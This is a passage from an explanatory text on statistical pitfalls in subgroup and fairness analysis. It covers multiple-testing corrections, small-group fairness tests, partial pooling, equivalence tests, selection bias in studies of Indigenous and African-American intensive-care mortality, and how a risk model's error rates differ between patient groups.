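Suppose the gap is the same for all patients and an analyst runs 20 independent interaction tests at the 5% level. On average, one will be significant. The probability of at least one false finding is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

Real subgroups overlap; for example, many older patients are also emergency patients. The average number of false findings is still one despite this overlap, but false findings tend to occur together, so they can seem to confirm each other.

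The best-known warning about subgroup analysis comes from ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988) reported its results for 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals. According to SHEU's *Astrology, aspirin and your heart*, the statistician Richard Peto objected in principle to going back through the data for subgroup results. He and his colleagues eventually agreed to a request for them, but first published an analysis by star sign.

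*Current misconception 3* gives the numbers of deaths within a month:

| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini or Libra | 150 | 147 |
| All others | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 (9.4%) | 1,016 (11.8%) |

Aspirin also appeared to halve mortality among Capricorns. Nobody believes that aspirin's effect depends on star sign, so these differences must be due to chance. If the two unlucky subgroups had been regions or ethnic groups, readers would probably have come up with an explanation.

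An interaction test would not have prevented the mistake. The published estimates were a 9% increase in mortality for Gemini and Libra and a 28% reduction for everyone else, with standard errors of 13 and 5 points. The difference is 37 points, with a standard error of about 14 and a p-value of about 0.01. But the 12 signs form 66 possible pairs, and the investigators chose this one after seeing the results.

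### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction, which Van Vogt and colleagues applied to their 49 tests, keeps the probability of any false finding at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. It also lowers power. With 20 tests, for example, the threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and a test that had 80% power before the correction has about 41% after it.

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false findings among all the findings an analyst reports. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The analyst ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $k$ with $0.05\,k/m$. The analyst then finds the last rank at which the p-value is below its threshold, and reports that result and all those ranked before it. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are as follows, and the rest are above 0.05:

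| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

The analyst would report five subgroups without a correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg and one with Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg limits false discoveries when the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. Its guarantee covers the list as a whole, not any one subgroup on it. That seems good enough for deciding which wards to look at more closely, but Bonferroni is safer if the hospital plans to name a single ward publicly.

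Both corrections require counting every test, including those the analyst ran and forgot. The research-methods blog Data Colada jokes about a researcher who gets a p-value of 0.14, splits the participants by their fathers' ages and gets 0.048. Naming the subgroups, cut-offs and scale before seeing the outcomes (*prespecification*) sets the number of tests in advance, and lets an analyst with one strong suspicion test it at the full 5% level. But prespecification does not add patients, so a test with 10% power still misses nine out of ten real interactions and overestimates the size of those it detects.

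### A fairness test that adapts to group size

The same problems arise when analysts audit a model's predictions for intersectional groups such as older Black women. Many audits flag any gap above a fixed size, such as 10 percentage points, whether the group has ten members or 10,000. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed limit with a significance test. The gap it tests is the share of the group that receives a favourable prediction minus the share of everyone else who receive one.

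The method sorts people into four cells by whether they are in the group and whether their prediction is favourable. If every cell has at least 30 people, it uses an ordinary Wald test. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test. The Bayesian test starts from a flat *prior*, which treats every possible division of people among the cells as equally plausible, and updates it with the observed counts. The program then draws many values of the gap from the updated distribution and takes the middle 95%. The group fails the test if that interval excludes zero.

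The Wald test needs replacing for small groups because it estimates uncertainty from the group's own rate $p$, using $p(1-p)/n$. If nobody in a tiny group receives a favourable prediction, $p$ is zero, and so is the group's estimated uncertainty. In a dataset on incomes, one intersectional group had two members, and the Wald interval for its gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, while the Bayesian interval ran from −19.0 to +48.8. Resampling the data, a common alternative, gave the same falsely narrow interval as the Wald test. For a group of 1,522 people, the Wald and Bayesian intervals were almost the same.

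The algorithm tests one group at a time, at a significance level the user chooses, so someone auditing 200 groups has to add a correction for multiple testing.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate the smallest group in which the test can detect a disadvantage. If 90% of all people receive an unfavourable prediction, a group needs at least 35 members to show a significant disadvantage, even if every member receives one. With a flat prior and $n$ unfavourable predictions out of $n$, the probability that the group's true rate is 90% or lower is $0.9^{\,n+1}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires this probability to be below 2.5%, which first happens at $n = 35$.

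A hospital might use a model that offers extra follow-up care to 10% of patients but to none of its 30 Native American patients. That group is too small for the test to flag the model, however biased it is. A smaller group can be enough when unfavourable predictions are rarer. If half of all patients receive one, the test can flag the model from a group of ten when at least nine of them do. The hospital could compare the model's risk scores instead of its yes-or-no decisions, since scores carry more information about each patient.

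A follow-up, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), measures only the part of a gap that chance cannot easily explain. This "significant excess" is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. A gap of 10 points with an interval from 4 to 16 has an excess of 4 points, and any gap whose interval includes zero has an excess of zero. The paper's training method, SAFER, penalizes a model mainly for gaps too large for chance to easily explain.

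Penalizing only statistically significant gaps can prevent a needless loss of accuracy. In a German credit dataset with about 31 groups, hardly any gaps were significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. A version of SAFER that penalized gaps regardless of significance raised the model's prediction error (log loss) from about 0.53 to 0.69, the same as giving everyone a probability of 50%. SAFER left the error almost unchanged at the same penalty strength.

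The title is an overstatement, though. As the paper acknowledges, a real disparity in a small group can stay below the threshold, and SAFER then does not apply the correction that would reduce it. In a hospital, a model that harms a rare intersectional group could therefore go uncorrected because so few patients belong to that group.

### Comparing a gap with the smallest detectable one

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), which tested audit methods on simulated patients, found that the largest gaps between groups were often not the ones with the strongest evidence. The benchmark covers 16 diseases, with 12,000 patients each, and 15 characteristics such as race, income and housing. The gap for each characteristic is the largest difference between any two of its categories in a model's true-positive or false-positive rate (the equalized odds difference).

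For each characteristic, Roy and colleagues calculated a minimum detectable gap,

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of people with the disease in the smallest category. The factor 2.8 corresponds to 80% power. They then counted the diseases in which each characteristic had a significant gap after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The rank correlation between this count and the raw gap was 0.56. When they divided each gap by its detectable minimum, the correlation rose to 0.78.

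| Characteristic | Average gap | Minimum detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.274 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.185 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 0.095 | 0.17 | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.034 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The gap was larger for race than for food security, but the evidence for it was weaker because the smallest racial category contained only about nine people with the disease. The gap for age was never significant. As Roy and colleagues stress, this does not show that the model treated all ages equally, since the test could not reliably have detected a gap of 0.113.

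The "minimum" is only a rough guide. The gap for disability was significant for every disease even though it was below the minimum, perhaps partly because the significance tests pooled three simulated sets of patients. The correlations also describe only 15 characteristics in simulated data, so they may not hold in a hospital.

The largest gap, 0.703, was between combinations of race and insurance. Roy and colleagues did not test it and rightly don't claim it as a finding. There were 14 combinations, and the smallest had about three people with the disease. When rates are this noisy, the difference between the highest and lowest of 14 will be large even if the true rates are identical.

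### Borrowing information from other groups

An analyst can estimate each small group's death rate separately, which gives wild results, or use one rate for everyone, which hides all differences. *Partial pooling* is a compromise. It pulls each group's rate towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the group is small. In its simplest form, the estimate for group $j$ is

$$\hat\theta_j = w_j\,\bar y_j + (1-w_j)\,\mu, \qquad w_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n_j},$$

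where $\bar y_j$ is the group's observed rate, $\mu$ the overall average, $n_j$ the group's size and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true rates across groups.

Suppose the overall death rate is 7%, the true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and $\sigma$ is 25 points. If 4 of 25 patients in one group die (16%), the weight on the group's own rate is $2^2/(2^2 + 25^2/25) = 0.14$ and the estimate is 8.2%. If 400 of 2,500 die, the weight is 0.94 and the estimate is 15.5%.

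*MAIHDA*, short for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy, applies this idea to intersectional groups. Two sexes, five ethnicities and four age bands, for example, give 40 groups. The analyst fits two models:

1. The first gives each group its own departure from the average log-odds of the outcome, and estimates the variance of these departures, $\tau^2$. In a logistic model, the share of all variation that lies between groups is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\pi^2/3)$.
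2. The second adds the separate effects of sex, ethnicity and age. The departures that remain are interactions, which show how far each group is from what its characteristics would predict if their effects simply added up.

If the variance is 0.24 in the first model, about 7% of the variation lies between groups. If it falls to 0.024 in the second, the separate effects account for 90% of the differences between groups. An intersection could still matter a great deal for one group. If one group out of 40 had odds of dying 2.7 times what the model predicts, that group alone would produce a variance of about 0.024, even if the other 39 fitted perfectly. Because the interactions are measured in log-odds, the analysis can also miss differences in percentage points.

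The main criticism of MAIHDA is that shrinkage can hide real harm in small groups. If the true death rate in the group of 25 is 16%, the pooled estimate of 8.2% is only about half the true rate. Its 95% interval, from about 5% to 12%, excludes the true rate because the model assigns almost no probability to a group being 9 points above the average.

Defenders of pooling are right that it reduces the average error across all groups and prevents many of the false alarms that come from testing each group separately. This makes it useful for ranking 40 groups about which nothing else is known. But pooling assumes that nothing known in advance sets any group apart, and that assumption fails when a group has a history of complaints. A pooled estimate is therefore a poor reason to dismiss those complaints. Publishing the raw counts alongside the pooled estimates would let readers see how much of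 a group's apparent safety comes from the model.

### An estimator for groups with few deaths

*Robust inference for risk heterogeneity under group imbalance* (Xu, Maity and Dubin, 2026) used a different approach to compare 37,043 White intensive care patients with 522 Asian, 943 Hispanic and 467 Native American patients in the American eICU database. Each minority group had between 42 and 68 deaths, and the analysis used 67 predictors.

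They assume that the log-odds of death in the two groups differ by a weighted sum of the predictors:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid V, \text{minority}) - \operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid V, \text{White}) = \alpha^\top V.$$

A machine-learning model first estimates the risk for White patients, who are numerous enough for a flexible model. The minority patients' data are then needed only to estimate the weights $\alpha$. Ordinary methods still estimate these poorly. A method that shrinks weights towards zero set all three of the reported weights to exactly zero, and without shrinkage two of them diverged towards infinity. Xu and colleagues instead use a *Neyman orthogonal* equation, in which small errors in the White patients' model, or in the weights that are not of interest, have almost no effect on the weight being estimated. The DR-learner relies on a similar idea.

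| Group and diagnosis | Estimated weight | 95% interval | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native American, overdose | 1.22 | 0.06 to 2.38 | 0.02 |
| Asian, cardiac arrest | 1.00 | 0.05 to 1.95 | 0.02 |
| Hispanic, diabetic ketoacidosis | 2.36 | 0.90 to 3.82 | < 0.01 |

Xu and colleagues interpret each weight as a racial gap in mortality among patients with that diagnosis. But in their equation, it acts as the coefficient on the product of race and diagnosis. A weight of 1.00 for cardiac arrest means the Asian–White odds ratio is 2.7 times as large for patients with cardiac arrest as for otherwise similar patients without it.

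The raw figures for cardiac arrest suggest a gap. Of 27 Asian patients, 11 died (41%), compared with 21% of White patients, although overall mortality was slightly lower among Asian patients. But the 95% confidence interval for the 41% runs from about 25% to 59%.

The evidence for the first two results is weak. Xu and colleagues do not explain how they chose these three pairs, and they report no correction for multiple testing. After a Bonferroni correction for only three tests, the only significant result would be the one for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. If they had looked at all 67 predictors in all three groups, about ten one-sided tests would be significant by chance.

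In simulations, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 92% to 95% of the time, even when the model for the majority was wrong. Without shrinkage, coverage was as low as 77%. But the smallest simulated minority had 3,000 patients, more than three times as many as any minority group in the eICU analysis. Xu and colleagues also prove that, when the minority is a small share of the data, the effective sample size is the number of minority patients. The method can therefore improve an estimate based on 27 patients, but the small sample still limits its precision.

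### Showing that a gap is small

Treating a non-significant result as proof of equality can do lasting harm. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin for preventing stroke after a recent transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke. Only 179 of its 585 patients were women. A subgroup analysis suggested that aspirin did not help women, and the US regulator approved this use for men only until 1998, when it included women.

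To show that a gap is small, an analyst needs an *equivalence test*. The analyst first chooses a margin, $\Delta$, the largest gap that would be small enough to ignore. The usual method then tests two hypotheses, each at the 5% level:

- the gap is $-\Delta$ or lower
- the gap is $+\Delta$ or higher

If we reject both the hypothesis that the gap is $-\Delta$ or lower and the hypothesis that it is $+\Delta$ or higher, we conclude that the gap lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval falls between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

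If the margin is 1 percentage point, an estimated gap of 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.4 passes because its interval, −0.5 to +0.9, falls within the margin. With a standard error of 1.5, the same estimate fails because its interval runs from −2.3 to +2.7. An ordinary test finds no significant gap in either case, but only the first result supports a claim of near-equality. The method also works for interactions, testing whether the gaps in two subgroups differ by less than the margin.

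A hospital that only wants to rule out worse outcomes for the minority can drop the lower limit and test whether the gap is below $+\Delta$. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

Choosing the margin is a moral decision as well as a statistical one. A 1-percentage-point gap in mortality means ten extra deaths among 1,000 minority patients, and minority patients may not agree that this is small enough to ignore. The hospital should therefore set the margin before seeing the results, preferably with patients involved.

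Showing equivalence also takes a lot of data. If the true gap is zero and about 7% of patients die, a hospital with equal numbers of patients in the two groups needs about 21,400 patients in total for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within 1 percentage point. If the minority group makes up 4% of patients, the hospital needs about 139,000. In most hospitals, the data on a small group will not be enough to establish a gap or rule one out.

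## Selection into care: the intensive-care mortality studies

National registries can overcome the problem of small numbers, but they include only people who reached the care they cover. If the groups reach that care at different stages of illness, comparing them can mislead. This distortion is called *selection bias*, and it arises because entry into the data depends on things related to both group and outcome.

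### How milder illness can look like better survival

Suppose a minority and a majority community are the same size and have the same age distribution. In each, 100 people a year develop severe pneumonia. They all need intensive care regardless of earlier treatment, and 20% of them die there. Another 200 people in each community develop a milder pneumonia. Those whose family doctor treats it early recover at home, and the rest get worse and go to intensive care, where 5% die. Family doctors give early treatment to 180 of these 200 people in the majority community but only 100 in the minority community.

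| Intensive-care patients | Majority deaths | Minority deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Severe pneumonia | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Milder pneumonia | 1 of 20 (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| All | 21 of 120 (17.5%) | 25 of 200 (12.5%) |

The minority's death rate in intensive care is 5 percentage points lower, although four more of its members die there. A researcher who knew which kind of pneumonia each patient had would find no gap in death rates within either kind. But if the records list only "pneumonia", belonging to the minority will seem to protect patients.

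Such a gap can also hide bad care. If slower treatment added 3 points to every minority patient's risk, 31 of the 200 would die (15.5%), still below the majority's rate. Selection can also work in the other direction. If doctors admitted minority patients only when they were sicker, they would seem to do worse even in a unit that treated everyone alike.

### The same pattern in two countries

Plečko and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared deaths after intensive-care admission in Australia and in Boston. In the table, the minority group's figure comes first in each pair.

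| | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 181 hospitals, 2018–2024 | One teaching hospital, 2008–2019 |
| Patients | 1,035,890 | 38,844 |
| Minority group | Indigenous (3.7%) | African-American (11.9%) |
| Median age | 50.6 / 66.6 | 60 / 67 |
| Admitted for a medical reason, not surgery | 69% / 45% | 75% / 60% |
| Died in hospital | 7.9% / 7.5% | 6.9% / 7.7% |

Indigenous patients died slightly more often than other Australians, while African-American patients died less often than White ones. The researchers then split each disparity into three parts, using the older formula that does not list interactions separately. With the signs reversed to give minority minus majority, the results in percentage points are:

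| | Confounded | Indirect | Direct | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | −1.8 | +2.7 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Boston | −1.1 | +1.3 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

Each part is statistically significant and has the same sign in both countries. The crude gaps have opposite signs only because the sizes of the parts differ between the countries.

The confounded part is negative mainly because minority patients were younger, by an average of 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 in Boston. Indigenous patients also lived in poorer areas, which raises the risk of death, but their younger age lowered it by more. Plečko and colleagues think minority patients enter intensive care younger because of chronic illness, poor access to primary care or both, so the −1.8 points should not be treated as good news. Part of this "confounding" may therefore result from selection into intensive care.

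The indirect part is positive because minority patients' admissions were more often medical and unplanned. Minority patients also had more chronic illness in Boston and greater frailty in Australia. Indigenous patients had higher severity scores than other Australian patients of the same age, but the Boston data showed no clear difference in severity (p = 0.30).

The direct part was surprising because minority patients were less likely to die than other patients of similar age, sex, recorded severity, diagnosis and type of admission. But the direct and indirect parts add up to +2.2 points in Australia and +0.3 in Boston, so the estimated overall effect of minority status after admission is harmful in both places.

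### Where the direct effect appears

The researchers next tested whether the pathways interact. The p-values were:

| Interaction | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Total–confounded | < 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Direct–indirect | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Direct–confounded | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Indirect–confounded | 0.03 | < 0.01 |
| All three pathways | 0.59 | 0.11 |

Some of this evidence is weak. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction across all ten tests would probably make the Australian results with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04 non-significant and leave the two at 0.02 borderline.

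Equations 10 to 12 of the intensive-care study omit a minus sign, so anyone repeating the tests should use the formulas in Plečko's 2024 methods paper. Without interactions, switching a patient from minority to majority should change the risk by as much as switching back, but in the opposite direction. The printed equations make the two changes equal in both size and direction, which is possible without interactions only if the effect is zero. The omission is probably a misprint, since the study cites the methods paper's procedure and reports the same five tests.

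The direct–indirect result suggested that the direct effect depends on patients' condition or type of admission. Plečko and colleagues therefore used causal forests to estimate the effect in 12 groups, defined by four age bands and three types of admission (medical, emergency surgery and elective surgery). The paper ends the youngest band at 54 in one place and at 49 in another. In both countries, the protective effect appeared among medical admissions but not surgical ones. The evidence that the effect varies with age is weaker, since the direct–confounded interaction was weak in Australia and absent in Boston.

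The indirect effect seems to be larger among older patients in both countries. Minority patients were more likely to need urgent admission in every age band, and the extra risk that comes with urgent admission rises with age.

### From better survival to worse primary care

Plečko and colleagues thought biology was unlikely to explain the protective effect, because a biological advantage should also help surgical patients, and because Indigenous Australians and African Americans have very different ancestry. Poverty did not seem to explain it either, since it should raise the risk of death.

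Their preferred explanation is that minority patients "tip over" into intensive care more easily. Family doctors catch many of the majority's medical problems early, so only the worst cases reach intensive care. Minority patients with less access to a family doctor arrive with less deadly illnesses that could have been treated sooner. The same selection occurs on a smaller scale in the pneumonia example.

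If that is right, minority patients should enter intensive care more often, especially for medical reasons. The Australian registry covers 98% of the country's intensive care units, so the researchers could compare admissions with census figures. Let $n_1(a,d,t)$ be the number of Indigenous people of age $a$ admitted for reason $d$ in year $t$, and $N_1(a,t)$ the number of Indigenous residents of that age. With $n_0$ and $N_0$ for everyone else, the age-adjusted risk ratio is

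$$RR(d) = \frac{\sum_{a,t} \dfrac{n_1(a,d,t)}{N_1(a,t)}\,P(a,t)}{\sum_{a,t} \dfrac{n_0(a,d,t)}{N_0(a,t)}\,P(a,t)},$$

where $P(a,t)$ gives both groups the age structure of the whole population. Indigenous people were 182% more likely to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely to enter after emergency surgery, but 14% less likely to enter after elective surgery.

These ratios are much higher than some earlier ones. In *Equity for Indigenous Australians in intensive care*, Secombe, Brown and colleagues (2019) put the overall admission rate at 1.2 times the expected rate. Age adjustment probably accounts for much of the difference, because the Indigenous population is younger and young people seldom need intensive care. Secombe and colleagues suggest that planned admissions are rarer because specialists are hard to reach in remote areas and Indigenous people in cities may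 face cultural and language barriers.

If Indigenous people are 2.8 times as likely as others to enter intensive care for a medical reason, their death rate there would have to be about a third of other patients' for the same share of each population to die after such an admission. The "protective" direct effect of half a percentage point is far too small to lower their death rate that much.

The researchers then looked at patients who left hospital alive. Minority patients were more likely to return to intensive care in both countries, and more clearly so in Boston, although the Boston data included only returns to the same hospital. Finally, Plečko and colleagues compared the patterns across the 12 cells:

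| Patterns compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Admission risk and protective effect, Australia | 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Readmission and protective effect, Australia | 0.74 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| Readmission and protective effect, Boston | 0.81 | 0.58 to 1 |
| Readmission and admission risk, Australia | 0.88 | 0.81 to 0.97 |

The patient groups with the largest excess of minority admissions also tended to have the strongest protective effect and the largest excess of readmissions. The researchers consider poor access to primary care a plausible common cause.

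### What 12 cells can support

These correlations are weaker evidence than their intervals suggest. The intervals come from resampling patients while keeping the same 12 cells, so they reflect how precisely the data measure each cell but not how easily a correlation across only 12 cells could arise by chance. A standard interval that treats the cells as the sample would run from about −0.17 to 0.81 for the first correlation and from 0.62 to 0.97 for the last.

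Even that overstates the evidence, because the cells are not independent. Two patterns that are both high in the four medical cells and low in the eight surgical ones will correlate strongly, whatever the reason. Much of the evidence may therefore be a single comparison between medical and surgical patients, who differ in many ways besides how much a family doctor could have helped them.

The results for emergency surgery also fit the explanation poorly. Indigenous people were 79% more likely to enter intensive care after emergency surgery, yet the study reports no protective effect among surgical patients. Perhaps family doctors can do less to prevent the injuries and sudden illnesses that lead to emergency operations, so the extra patients are no less ill than the others. If so, a high admission rate alone does not show that patients arrived with milder illness.

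The readmission results could also have arisen without any difference in primary care. Only survivors can be readmitted, so if more minority patients who are frail survive their first stay, more of them will be at risk of a second, which could link survival to readmission.

### More illness or milder illness

A group can have more admissions simply because it has more disease. If the minority community in the pneumonia example had twice as many cases of both kinds and equally good doctors, its admissions would double but its death rate in intensive care would match the majority's. More admissions can therefore explain a lower death rate only if the extra patients are less ill. Plečko and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for how common each disease is in the population.

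The recorded severity scores do not obviously support selection as the explanation. Indigenous patients had higher scores than other patients of the same age, and the direct effect already compares patients with similar scores. Selection can explain that effect only if minority patients were less ill than their scores implied, which is possible. For example, diabetic ketoacidosis can produce alarming blood results, but most patients recover quickly with treatment, and good primary care can often prevent it. An analysis that adjusted for a broad category of diagnosis could miss the difference.

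The scores may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. In *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021) examined 166,751 American admissions, some from the same Boston hospital. They divided the number of deaths by the number that each score predicted. With the APACHE IVa score, the ratio was 0.67 for Black patients and 0.76 for White patients. With the OASIS score, which they applied to the Boston data, it was 0.68 for Black patients and 0.81 for White patients. Both scores predicted too many deaths in every group, but the error was larger for Black patients.

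If these ratios held for patients with a predicted risk of 10%, mortality would be 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points lower among Black patients than among White patients with the same score. That is about the size of the direct effect in Boston. Plečko and colleagues used a different score in Boston, SOFA, which rates the failure of six organ systems, but Sarkar and colleagues found a similar pattern with SOFA.

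This agreement makes the Boston result more believable as a description but doesn't explain it. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that some patients score highly because of long-standing organ damage. Someone whose kidneys have worked poorly for years gets points for kidney failure without being any worse than usual. Such errors could produce a protective direct effect even if both groups reached intensive care at the same stage of illness. Comparing each patient's results with their own from before the illness would help separate this explanation from late access to a doctor.

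The Boston data lack income, which adds to the uncertainty. Plečko and colleagues argue that adjusting for income would make the protective effect larger, because minority patients tend to be poorer and poverty raises the risk of death. But under their own explanation, the adjustment could also shrink the effect. If poor people of any race see a doctor late and reach intensive care with preventable illnesses, low income would account for some of the apparent protection.

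### A contrary result from the same registry

An earlier study of the same Australian registry, *Twelve‐month mortality outcomes for Indigenous and non‐Indigenous people admitted to intensive care* (Secombe, Brown and colleagues, 2022), found higher adjusted mortality among Indigenous patients. It covered 330,712 admissions from 2017 to 2019. After adjustment for age, diagnosis, severity and the wealth of the home area, the odds ratio was 1.11 (interval 1.01 to 1.22) for death in hospital and 1.24 (1.16 to 1.33) for death within a year. Paul Secombe and David Pilcher worked on both studies.

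The studies cover different years and use different statistical models and adjustments. Plečko and colleagues adjusted for whether the admission was elective, but Secombe and colleagues do not list this among the adjustments for these odds ratios. Only 22% of Indigenous admissions in the earlier study were planned, compared with 41% of others, and patients with unplanned admissions are more likely to die. This difference in adjustment might explain why the estimates have opposite signs, though nobody seems to have tested it. Until someone does, the direct effect of −0.5 points in Australia looks fragile.

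The year-long follow-up also shows how much a hospital death rate can leave out. The unadjusted one-year death rates were 15.8% for Indigenous patients and 15.7% for others, although the Indigenous patients were about 15 years younger. Indigenous patients died at 1.51 times the rate of other patients among people aged 50 or under, and at 1.21 times the rate among older people. The ratio across all ages was only 1.01 because the Indigenous patients' younger ages offset their higher death rates within each age group.

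Indigenous status is uncertain in both studies. Plečko and colleagues left out 58,788 patients with no recorded status, more than the 38,736 they counted as Indigenous. Imputing the missing values hardly changed their results, but this assumes that status was no more likely to be missing for Indigenous patients than for similar non-Indigenous patients. Imputation also cannot correct statuses that were recorded wrongly.

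Secombe and colleagues found poor agreement between the registry and national death records. When they counted anyone listed as Indigenous in either source, the odds ratio for death within a year rose from 1.24 to 1.55. That increase is probably exaggerated by another case of selection bias. Death records exist only for people who have died, so using them could add Indigenous patients who died but none who survived.

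### Moving chronic illness in the diagram

The choice to treat chronic illness as a mediator, rather than as a confounder as in Plečko's methods paper, affects both the interaction tests and how to read the decomposition.

The later study measures the direct effect by comparing minority patients with majority patients who have the same confounders and mediators. Moving chronic illness between the confounders and the mediators leaves this comparison unchanged, so the direct part would still be −1.0 points and the other two parts would still add up to +0.2. But the split between those two, −1.1 confounded and +1.3 indirect, could change a great deal. The claim that African-American patients die more often because of worse health before admission therefore depends partly on a judgement that race affects chronic illness. That judgement seems right, given what is known about access to care, but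 the hospital's data cannot confirm it.

The methods paper also includes treatment among the mediators, which changes the direct effect. If doctors gave minority patients less effective treatment, the harm would be part of the indirect effect in the methods paper but part of the direct effect in the later study, which does not include treatment as a mediator. The later study's direct effect therefore combines any differences in care with selection and errors in the severity scores, so it could be protective overall even if some differences in treatment harmed minority patients.

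Plečko and colleagues rightly warn that the sign of an effect does not show whether anyone discriminated. But they go too far in concluding that the disparities result from what happened before patients entered intensive care. Their data are consistent with that conclusion, but they did not measure the care patients received after admission.

### A map of admission risk

The study ends with a practical tool, the Indigenous Intensive Care Equity Radar. It maps how much more likely Indigenous people are than other residents of the same area to enter intensive care, after adjustment for age. The researchers treat this excess as a possible sign of poor access to primary care and sort areas into five categories:

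| Excess risk of admission | Category |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 10–50% | Moderate |
| 50–100% | Substantial |
| 100–200% | Severe |
| Above 200% | Extreme |

Indigenous people were more than four times as likely as non-Indigenous people to enter intensive care in parts of south-west Perth, and up to ten times as likely in parts of the northern outback.

Differences this large deserve investigation whatever causes them, and the map doesn't depend on the disputed direct effect. A health authority could use the map to decide where to check access to family doctors first. It should also look at the number of admissions, because a few patients can change the category of an area with a small Indigenous population. High rates of kidney disease or injury could also produce excess admissions where primary care is good.

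A low excess is harder to interpret. If Indigenous people in an area cannot reach intensive care, or doctors are slow to refer them, few would be admitted and the map would show little or no excess risk there. To find such areas, the authority would need to count the people who became critically ill and died without being admitted.

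## When a model's errors differ between groups of patients

The severity scores in the intensive-care studies overestimated risk more for Black patients than for White patients. But even a model that is as accurate as the data allow can make different errors in different groups, so unequal errors do not always mean that a model is badly made.

### Measuring errors by group

Suppose the invented hospital has a model that estimates each arriving patient's risk of death. Staff closely monitor everyone with an estimated risk of 10% or more. To compare the groups, the director can calculate four measures for each:

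- *sensitivity*, the share of patients who died whom the model had flagged
- the *false-positive rate*, the share of survivors whom the model had flagged (100% minus this rate is the *specificity*)
- *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who died
- *calibration*, or how closely the death rate among patients with a given score matches that score

A model meets *equalized odds* if the groups have the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate.

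Barocas, Guo and colleagues warn in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) that most well-known comparisons of this kind are exploratory, because it is hard to account for everything else that affects a model's performance.

### Why an accurate model has unequal error rates

Suppose the hospital's model gives only three scores and is perfectly calibrated in both groups:

| Estimated risk | Minority deaths | Majority deaths |
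|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 of 500 | 50 of 2,500 |
| 10% | 30 of 300 | 130 of 1,300 |
| 30% | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 |

Staff monitor everyone in the lower two rows. The other measures still differ:

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% (90 of 100) | 79% (190 of 240) |
| False-positive rate | 46% (410 of 900) | 35% (1,310 of 3,760) |
| Positive predictive value | 18% (90 of 500) | 13% (190 of 1,500) |

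The model misses a larger share of deaths among majority patients because more of those deaths occur in low-risk patients. It raises more false alarms among minority patients because more of them survive despite a high risk. Both differences come from how risk is distributed in each group, a problem economists call infra-marginality.

The hospital could nearly achieve equalized odds by monitoring only a random 64% of the minority patients with a 10% risk. Sensitivity would then be 79% in both groups, and the false-positive rates would be 34.7% and 34.8%. But about 108 minority patients would lose monitoring, and about 11 of them would die, while staff kept monitoring every majority patient with the same risk.

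Calibration alone is not enough either. If the model gave every majority patient a risk of 6%, it would be calibrated for that group but would flag none of the 240 who died.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues work out which of these measures would be equal if a hospital had the best possible model, meaning one that returns the true average risk for patients with the same recorded characteristics. The answer depends on how the groups differ. Two of their cases suit outcomes that a patient's characteristics help to cause, such as death:

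- *Covariate shift*: the groups have different characteristics, but patients with the same characteristics have the same risk. For example, minority patients arrive sicker, but equally sick patients die equally often.
- *Outcome shift*: the groups have the same characteristics, but the same characteristics carry different risks, perhaps because of unrecorded frailty or slower treatment.

The other two suit diseases that cause what the model sees, as an enlarged heart causes the shadow on an X-ray:

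- *Label shift*: the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both.
- *Presentation shift*: the disease is equally common but looks different, like a rash on lighter and darker skin.

Let $X$ be the group, $Y$ the outcome and $R$ the model's score. *Sufficiency* means that patients with the same score have the same risk in both groups, written $Y \perp X \mid R$. *Separation* means that patients with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups, written $R \perp X \mid Y$. Separation guarantees equalized odds at any threshold.

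| How the groups differ | Sufficiency, model not told the group | Sufficiency, model told the group | Separation, model not told the group | Separation, model told the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
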